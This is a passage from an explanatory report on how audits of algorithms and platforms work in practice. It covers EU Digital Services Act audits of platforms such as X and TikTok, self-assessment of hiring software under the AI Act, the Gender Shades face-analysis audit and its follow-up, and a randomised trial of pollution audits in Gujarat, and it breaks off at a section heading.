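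Auditors mostly chose the first approach. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that, on Articles 34 and 35, auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether the company had documented its process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. EY, for example, inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds in YouTube's risk assessment, but Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to assess the risks of a new feature. They did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed before its launch, which would have required them to judge what counts as a "critical impact".

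The auditors were most cautious about recommender systems. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no "form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems, because algorithms may not work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and argues that possible malfunction and bias are reasons to examine an algorithm. EY did inspect some of YouTube's code and documentation, and confirmed that the main parameters matched the public description. This helps to verify compliance with a transparency duty, but does not show how the algorithm affects users.

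### How auditors tested recommender systems and advertising

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares how the first-round auditors of four platforms tested three duties that depend on algorithms. Platforms must let users change how their feed works, must not profile users for advertising if they know with "reasonable certainty" that those users are minors, and must not target advertisements using sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation.

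| Platform and auditor | Control over the feed | Advertising to minors | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Accepted the age that users state | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for their data |
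| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not confirm that the options worked throughout the period | Did not examine how TikTok determines age | Tested that the system blocks forbidden keywords |

These checks differ in what problems they could have found. EY's comparison on YouTube could have revealed an option that did nothing, though EY did not report how much the recommendations changed. Its check on Facebook would have missed such an option, because a button can be easy to find and still have no effect. The keyword test at TikTok would miss an advertiser who targeted people with an illness through their viewing habits.

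Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting data. If this pattern is common, companies get more favourable conclusions from auditors who ask fewer questions. But four reports from two firms are too few to show that it is common, and the researchers read only the public versions, so they may have missed more thorough tests described in confidential annexes.

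Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds. For instance, an auditor could create 200 new accounts in matched pairs, have both accounts in each pair watch the same videos, and turn off profiling in only one. If the two feeds remained equally personalised, the option to turn off profiling would not be working. Simulation avoids relying on the platform's own explanations, which can be wrong. An earlier study they cite found that TikTok had explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although these accounts had never commented on anything. However, session length or account settings can change the result of a simulation, and platforms alter their algorithms so often that a finding may soon be out of date.

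### Disclaimers during investigations

Auditors gave no conclusion on some duties. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, which advises its members that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the company over it. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers of opinion on Articles 34 and 35 for this reason. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, although it reported that Meta had cooperated fully.

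The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the group's advice and was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data but failed to produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a way of reducing risk, and FTI expected it to consider that leaving the posts up could also create risk.

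X's worse results do not prove that FTI was stricter, because X may have been less compliant than the other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges. FTI did reach conclusions during an investigation, which shows that an auditor can do so. But those conclusions were largely about procedure. FTI faulted X for what it had failed to analyse and did not measure the harm itself.

X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the duties was uncertain and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. The Act allows a company to refuse if it gives reasons, and the auditor does not have to approve them.

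For the next audit, X hired BDO. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers the ten months to June 2025 and 75 requirements:

- On 51 requirements, BDO's conclusion was positive or positive with comments.
- On 14, X reported that the situation had never arisen, so BDO assessed only the design of X's processes.
- On 10, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks, BDO gave no conclusion because the Commission was investigating.

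The 14 requirements that supposedly never applied include the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform of X's size had no such users in ten months. X may instead have defined "frequently" or "manifestly" so that nobody qualified. BDO's report makes X responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks.

BDO gave X an overall opinion of "Negative (Qualified)" but said it would have been "positive with comments" without the 10 gaps. The Delegated Regulation reserves a negative opinion for companies with at least one negative conclusion, and X had none. In the same situation, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. FTI's earlier overall opinion on X had to be negative, so the overall opinions alone show no change between the two years, even though FTI found X's risk management deficient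 and BDO reached no view on it.

Albert argues that X replaced FTI with an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. Companies may change auditors freely, other EU rules require them to do so periodically, and BDO withheld its opinion as EY and KPMG had done elsewhere. But of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. Whatever X intended, the change meant nobody followed up on FTI's findings in the next audit.

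Pornhub, which FTI also audits, shows that a company can keep a critical auditor without acting on its findings. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. The repeated finding has not protected any children so far, but it is useful to a regulator because it documents that the company knew of the problem and chose not to fix it.

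### The auditors' defence

Auditors' strongest argument for caution on systemic risk is that there is no established standard for compliance. If each auditor chose its own threshold for an acceptable risk to elections, two platforms could behave identically and receive opposite opinions. BDO warns that different acceptable measurement methods can produce materially different results, and KPMG calls for further guidance. Holznagel accepts that audit opinions would become more subjective, but compares them to the differing judgments of lower courts, from which a consensus can emerge.

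Audits of how platforms protect minors suggest that guidance helps auditors. According to KPMG's summary, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines self-declared age is not a sufficient check, and platforms should verify age where content is high-risk. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they would have given EY a reason to question Meta's reliance on users' stated age. FTI had a published standard to refer to by the time of its second finding against Pornhub. There are no comparable guidelines for auditors on how often a feed may repeat videos about self-harm.

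Reasonable assurance does not require an auditor to see all the evidence in existence, so an auditor can still reach an opinion on a platform under investigation, even though the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. BDO justified its disclaimer by writing that it had not obtained sufficient documentation of the reasons or criteria behind the proceedings against X, and so could not design suitable tests. It could have tested X's risk management against the Act, reported what it found and added that the Commission might know more. Holznagel even thinks that an open investigation should give auditors the "reasonable doubts" that oblige them to test algorithms.

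Albert suspects that auditors are really worried about liability, because a company or regulator could challenge an auditor whose opinion the Commission later contradicted. In its report, BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone except X. The worry is understandable, but protecting auditors who reach reasonable conclusions in good faith would address it without leaving gaps in the audits.

It is also unclear whether the disclaimers are lawful. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits auditors to skip a duty that is under investigation. BDO cites a provision of the Delegated Regulation that requires auditors to explain why they could not reach an opinion, so the rules anticipate some gaps. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not taken a formal position. Readers at least know from a disclaimer that the auditor has no opinion.

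### What the Commission found on the same duties

According to KPMG's count, the Commission had sent companies 58 requests for information under the Act by January 2026, and 15 of these requests had led to investigations. Most requests concerned the assessment and reduction of systemic risks, followed by recommender systems. The auditors had offered the least assurance in these same areas.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that it had preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to deal with the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system. The more a user interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed shows, which can harm the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the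 finding covers Articles 34 and 35. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major social media platform.

TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission objected that it had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards. A purely procedural audit could easily have passed TikTok because it had documented the risk, but KPMG disclaimed an opinion on both duties in the first round. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still contest it. The company called an earlier preliminary finding, on its addictive design, "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

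Other cases follow the same pattern. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, partly because its advertising archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. The archive was one of the subjects on which BDO had given no conclusion a few months earlier. The Commission has also fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. AliExpress had received disclaimers on systemic risk in the first round of audits.

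The auditors neither contradicted nor anticipated the Commission in these cases, which therefore cannot show how accurate DSA audits are. FTI's negative conclusions on X's risk management could be a test, but the Commission had not ruled on that part of the case when Albert wrote. Positive conclusions are even harder to check, because the Commission tends to investigate companies it already suspects.

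One second-round audit suggests that auditors can judge a platform's design when they try. The auditor gave a platform that KPMG does not name a negative conclusion on manipulative design, citing its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. Infinite scroll was also part of the Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026. If the Commission confirms that finding, other auditors will have a benchmark for similar feeds, since the Delegated Regulation lists enforcement decisions among the sources they can use.

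### ChatGPT's first audit

On 31 August 2026 the Commission brought OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT into the scheme as a very large search engine. The three services named in the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Under the Delegated Regulation, the first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that period's start. OpenAI's first audit report is therefore due around the end of December 2027. OpenAI then has a month for the implementation report and three more months for publication, so the public may not see the audit report until April 2028.

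The auditor will first need to know which parts of ChatGPT the audit covers. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is still open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, because Article 34 also covers systems related to the designated service. If OpenAI takes the view that only search is covered, and its auditor adopts the company's definitions as EY did with Meta's, the audit could leave out most of what people do with ChatGPT.

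The Delegated Regulation mentions chat functions based on large language models. The auditor should start with the company's own controls and choose tests based on the quality of those controls. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests in simulated environments. But if the Commission opens an investigation into ChatGPT's risk assessment before the end of 2027, an auditor that follows the European Contact Group's advice may give no conclusion on that assessment.

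## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as "high-risk". Before a company sells such software in the EU, it must show that the software meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The company that makes the software does this assessment itself, whereas the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire an outside auditor. Conformity assessment of hiring software is therefore not an audit in the sense used so far, because nobody independent has to examine the software before employers start using it.

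The Act calls the maker of a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". For the invented CV-scoring tool from the earlier sections, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Some hiring software is exempt from the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A system on the Act's list of sensitive uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, according to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). A program that converts CVs to a standard format might qualify, but one that picks whom to interview would not. The company decides for itself whether the exemption applies, as in New York, but unlike there, it must document its reasoning, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's guidelines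 on these classifications were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### What the vendor must do

*Article 9* of the Act, on risk management, requires the vendor to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The vendor must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, take measures against the risks and update the analysis with data from real customers. One risk of the CV tool is that it rejects nearly all women aged 50 or older. A foreseeable misuse is that an employer uses the scores to set salaries.

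The vendor must also test the tool against predefined metrics and thresholds before selling it. Neither Amsterdam nor Maryland's crime laboratory had set such thresholds, so this rule addresses a real weakness. However, the vendor chooses the thresholds, and the Act only requires them to be "appropriate to the intended purpose".

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the tool, so a vendor that trained it on applications to Dutch banks could not assume it was ready for Spanish hotels. The vendor must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take measures against them. This covers more groups than New York's audits do, because EU law prohibits discrimination at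 work by age and disability as well as by sex and ethnicity. Article 10 covers only the data, so the vendor depends on the tests it designed under Article 9 to find out how the finished tool treats each group.

The vendor then writes technical documentation to show that the tool meets these requirements and others on record-keeping, instructions for employers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The vendor also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and incident handling. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the documentation and scale the quality system to their size.

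Only now does the conformity assessment itself begin. The procedure for self-assessment, which the Act calls "internal control", is in Annex VI. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the text, which consists of three checks by the provider:

- It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
- It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system complies.
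- It verifies that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

Annex VI requires no new tests at this stage, and the people who wrote the documentation may also examine it. If the vendor's bias test left out every applicant who did not state their ethnicity, someone would have to notice the omission while reading the documentation.

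If the vendor is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in the EU database and adds the CE marking. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the legal definition of the CE marking as a marking by which "a provider indicates" that a system conforms. The CE marking on the CV tool would therefore be the vendor's own statement. If an outside body has taken part, its identification number follows the marking, so an employer can tell whether the vendor assessed the tool alone.

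The vendor must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or any change to the tool's intended purpose. No new assessment is necessary if the tool keeps learning from new applications and the vendor described the resulting changes in advance. The tool's selection rates could therefore drift a long way without triggering a new assessment, and the vendor's monitoring would have to detect the drift.

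### When an outside body must assess a system

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of hiring systems to use internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Notified bodies are independent assessors that EU countries have designated to assess conformity. A provider may also hire an outside auditor but must still do its own assessment. Accounts of the Act often state, contrary to the regulation, that all high-risk systems need an outside assessment. *Can AI be Auditable?*, for instance, lists hiring systems among those that "notified bodies" evaluate before deployment.

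| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, law enforcement and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

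For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for outside assessment. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and afterwards monitors the quality system. It can also demand further evidence, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. An outside assessor of the CV tool could therefore have rerun the bias test that left out applicants of unknown ethnicity.

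Jacobs and colleagues found a gap in how the Act classifies AI in products. An AI safety component counts as high-risk under the rules for products only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment. Otherwise, those high-risk rules do not apply, even if adding the AI made the product more dangerous. Some custom-made medical software falls into this gap, although a wrong output could contribute to a death. Other product laws require an outside assessment but let the manufacturer choose a procedure in which nobody audits the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves and monitors outside assessors, so their employer has a stake in how much outside assessment the law requires, though their comparison of the legal texts does not depend on that interest.

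### Standards and certificates

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations develop at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. For the vendor of the CV tool, a standard could replace a vague phrase like "sufficiently representative" with specific steps. But if a standard lets each provider choose its own error rate, as ASB 018 does for DNA software, a tool with a very lenient limit gets the same presumption as a tool with a strict one.

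These standards are late. The German technology association VDE describes EN 18228, the standard on risk management, as newly developed. It turns Article 9 into a structured process and goes further than ISO 14971, the older standard for medical devices, because providers must also assess risks such as discrimination and intrusion into privacy, and set criteria for when these are acceptable. A draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. When lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they cited the delay in standards as an obstacle to applying it. A finished standard creates no presumption of conformity until it is listed in the Official Journal.

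While harmonised standards are delayed, and unless the Commission issues "common specifications" instead, every provider of a high-risk biometric system must go to a notified body. The vendor of the CV tool still assesses itself, but has only the general wording of the Act to measure the tool against.

Companies can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for AI management systems. It covers the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. An auditor would check that the vendor of the CV tool has a process for testing bias, that staff follow it and that managers review the results. The certificate does not establish that the tool treats applicants fairly, because the vendor could keep it after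 recording that the tool selects only 8 of 100 older women, discussing the result and accepting the risk.

Accreditation bodies also distinguish between certifying products and certifying management systems. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of these bodies recommends that assessors working under Annex VII follow ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. The association preferred it to the standard for management system certifiers, on which ISO/IEC 42006 builds, because Annex VII involves "more than just a QMS audit". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also creates no presumption of conformity by itself, though it may help a vendor organise the work that the Act requires.

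### The new timetable

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, no vendor of hiring software has had to complete the procedure, so there is no evidence from practice about how often self-assessments are wrong.

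Many tools will remain outside the rules even after 2 December 2027. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without any assessment. The Act will apply only once the vendor significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, but systems for private employers have no such deadline. This could discourage improvements, because a vendor that redesigns an old tool to make it fairer may have to comply with the whole Act, while a competitor that leaves its tool unchanged does not.

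### Testing for bias with sensitive data

To test whether the CV tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the vendor has to know which applicants belong to it. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so the vendor could discover the problem affecting older women using ordinary personal data, but testing for bias by ethnicity or disability would be harder.

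The Omnibus moved the exception for bias testing into a new Article 4a, which already applies. A provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It must also:

- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- limit re-use of the data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes;
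- restrict access to authorised people and document that access;
- not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed the data.

General data protection law also continues to apply. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They also extended the exception to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk, without requiring these additional users to test for bias.

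Including employers matters because the vendor seldom knows applicants' ethnicity, whereas an employer might have asked. The employer may not simply pass those records on, but it could compare them with the tool's decisions and send the vendor only totals. If three employers report that the tool selected 9 of 60, 6 of 50 and 12 of 70 minority applicants, the vendor can calculate an overall selection rate of 15% (27 of 180) without seeing anyone's record. The vendor would have to trust the employers' counts, as the journalists in Amsterdam had to trust the city's. Adding the figures together could also hide one employer with much worse results, as it can in New York.

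The conditions protect applicants' privacy, but they also make it harder for anyone, including an independent auditor, to check whether the tool discriminates. On a strict reading, the ban on access by other parties applies to outside auditors. An auditor who doubts the vendor's bias test a year later may also find that the vendor has deleted the data, as the law requires. The privacy protection matters because a leak of thousands of applicants' health records or religious beliefs could do more harm than a slightly biased score.

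The requirement to consider synthetic data first deserves some caution, because one of New York's audits included randomly generated scores. A vendor has good grounds to record that synthetic applicants cannot replace real ones in testing how the tool performs in use.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after all measures "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges. In practice the vendor judges first, because it must finish its risk management before it can sell the tool.

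No test can settle this question. In a hypothetical case, the vendor could shrink the gap between the selection rates of qualified men and qualified women from 20 percentage points to 8 if employers interviewed 30 more people per 1,000 applicants, and to 2 if they interviewed 90 more. Engineers can measure the gaps and count the interviews, but whether to stop at 8 points depends on how much an employer's time is worth compared with a qualified woman's chance of a job. The vendor's customers are the employers who pay for the interviews, not the women who are turned away.

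*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable risk to the established principle in safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The company therefore cannot ignore a cheap fix, but someone still has to put a value on the harm. Article 9 may be stricter, because it requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying information. A provider might argue that this excludes the risk that every employer using the same tool will reject the same applicant.

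If a provider has to write down its criteria, as EN 18228 envisages, an authority can at least see the provider's judgement and dispute it, but the applicants have no part in making it. If they objected to profiling itself, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, the provider could treat the objection as outside its risk assessment.

### Self-assessment or outside assessment

Lawmakers chose self-assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 125*, because professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while systems like hiring software pose different risks. For example, a certifier who inspects lifts may not know how to test a CV tool for discrimination. The recital presents the choice as suitable "at least in an initial phase". Assessors are also scarce because EU countries have been slow to set up the system for designating them. If every hiring tool needed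 an outside assessment in December 2027, vendors might wait months for an appointment, and small companies would struggle most with the fees.

The provider also knows its tool better than any outside assessor and can fix problems during development. A weakness of outside assessment is that the provider pays for it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement, and audits of large platforms show how cautious paid auditors can be.

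Self-assessment is meant to work with market surveillance, in which national authorities check systems already on sale. They can demand the documentation and order corrections. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the surveillance authority. If the tool is part of a very large platform such as LinkedIn, the Commission's AI Office supervises the tool, starting from the platform's risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act.

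When a vendor assesses its own hiring software, it sets the thresholds, runs the tests, decides which risks are acceptable and then reviews its own paperwork. Each step gives it an opportunity to overlook a problem that would delay the sale. *Can AI be Auditable?* adds that outsiders find internal audits less credible and that companies rarely disclose the results. Defending self-assessment on the grounds that certifiers lack experience is partly circular, because they will not learn to assess hiring software if nobody asks them to.

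Much therefore depends on how often the authorities examine hiring tools. If an authority examined 2% of them each year, chosen at random, a vendor would have only about a 10% chance of being examined within five years. Complaints could direct the authority to the worst tools, but New York's experience suggests that applicants rarely know enough to complain. New York's regulator also missed most of the potential problems in the material it reviewed. Europe's authorities will need staff who can test a hiring tool as well as read its documentation.

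The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess hiring software under all or part of Annex VII. It could, for example, have them examine the technical documentation and let vendors assess their own quality management systems. Before doing so, it must consider how effective self-assessment has been and whether there are enough notified bodies. Vendors' declarations of compliance do not show whether self-assessment is effective, since every vendor that sells a tool will have made one. Authorities could find out by retesting a random sample of tools and comparing the results with the vendors' documentation.

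## Two studies that measured what audits changed

Retesting can also show whether an audit changed anything. In the US, researchers retested commercial face-analysis software after a public audit found that it often misclassified darker-skinned women. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists compared factories under two systems of pollution audit. The Gujarat study did not involve AI, but it provides much better evidence of cause and effect because the economists assigned factories to the two systems at random.

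### How Gender Shades measured errors

In 2017 several companies sold software that guessed from a photo whether a person was male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that existing test photos included few darker-skinned women. In one US government dataset, they were only 4.4% of the people. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin types, which the researchers split into "lighter" and "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new dataset.

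The researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The companies had not invited the audit, and the researchers used only the access that any software developer could get. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the audit was not fully independent of Microsoft. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

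| Product, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the photos. If IBM's software had made errors at these rates on a dataset with the same mix of people as the US government's, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

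The portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution, which could have explained some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones. There, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The researchers caution that skin colour may not be the whole cause, because it may correlate with facial features or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

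### The retest in 2018

The researchers sent the three companies the paper on 19 December 2017, without naming the companies in it. The New York Times reported the results with the names on 9 February 2018. The procedure resembles one from computer security, in which researchers warn a company about a flaw before they publish it. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

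In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the audit? | Errors on darker women, 2017 | Errors on darker women, 2018 | Errors on everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
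| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The dataset contains about 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's software misclassified roughly 56 of them in 2017 and four in 2018. The companies reduced their errors on darker-skinned women without making more errors on other groups overall, so fairness and accuracy did not conflict in this case.

### Other explanations for the improvement

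The table doesn't show whether the companies that were not named also improved, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's software misclassified 49% of darker-skinned women that year, it improved as much as IBM's did, without being named. The two groups of companies also differed in other ways, so the table can't be read as an experiment. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen the named companies partly for their market share. The follow-up included Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos therefore knew about the audit and may have acted on it.

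Face-analysis software was also improving in general. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, but this is weak evidence that the audit was responsible, because any general improvement would have helped most where there were the most errors. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is better evidence. IBM's speed suggests that it began work before the newspaper report, perhaps because it expected one. The study can't separate the effect of being named from the effect of learning about the errors.

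The companies might also have tuned their software to this particular test. They did not have the dataset, but the paper described it well enough for IBM to build its own version. A second dataset with different photos but the same balance of people would have shown whether the improvement extended beyond this test.

In its own test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Two honest measurements can disagree this much if they count different answers, and IBM counted only those in which its software was at least 99% confident. Suppose the software misclassifies 17 of 100 women, but is at least 99% confident about only 60 of them and gets two of those wrong. Its error rate is 17% for all 100 women but 3.3% for those 60. IBM's figure is useful to a customer who discards the less certain answers, but it would mislead a customer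 who uses every answer.

Buolamwini co-wrote both the audit and the study of its effects, so she had an interest in finding that the audit had worked. The error rates are fairly clear-cut, but the claim that the audit caused them to fall is more open to interpretation.

### What happened to the products

A lower error rate on this test does not necessarily mean less harm. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms for face recognition, a different task from classifying someone's sex. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Such errors can lead police to the wrong suspect. IBM also created a new problem when it tried to fix the bias, because it built a more diverse dataset from photos posted on Flickr without the consent of the people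 in them.

After the protests against racism in June 2020, IBM shut down its face recognition product and left the market. Amazon stopped police from using its software for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to the police until there was a federal law governing it. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex, which by then made almost no errors on the researchers' test. The protests probably influenced the 2020 decisions more than an audit from two years earlier, but campaigners, shareholders and a US senator had cited the audit when they objected to police use of the technology. Many of their objections, like those of Amsterdam's welfare recipients, did not depend on error rates.

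### The trial of pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year. By 2009 the board, the auditors and the factories agreed that the results were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

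The trial covered 473 factories in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network to which the economists belong. The researchers left 240 factories in the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A common pool paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
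- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A regulator who relied on the auditors' reports would have missed at least 52 of every 59 violators. Auditors placed nearly three-quarters of factories just below the limit, when only 19% were in that range. They charged about 24,000 rupees on average, although a full audit cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests.

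Under the old system, 29% of reports falsely showed pollution below the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the result.

The factories' pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This unit is based on how widely the factories' readings vary, which lets researchers combine different pollutants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme violations. These threats were credible because the board had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of factories for some time in the year before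 the trial.

### Which change made the difference

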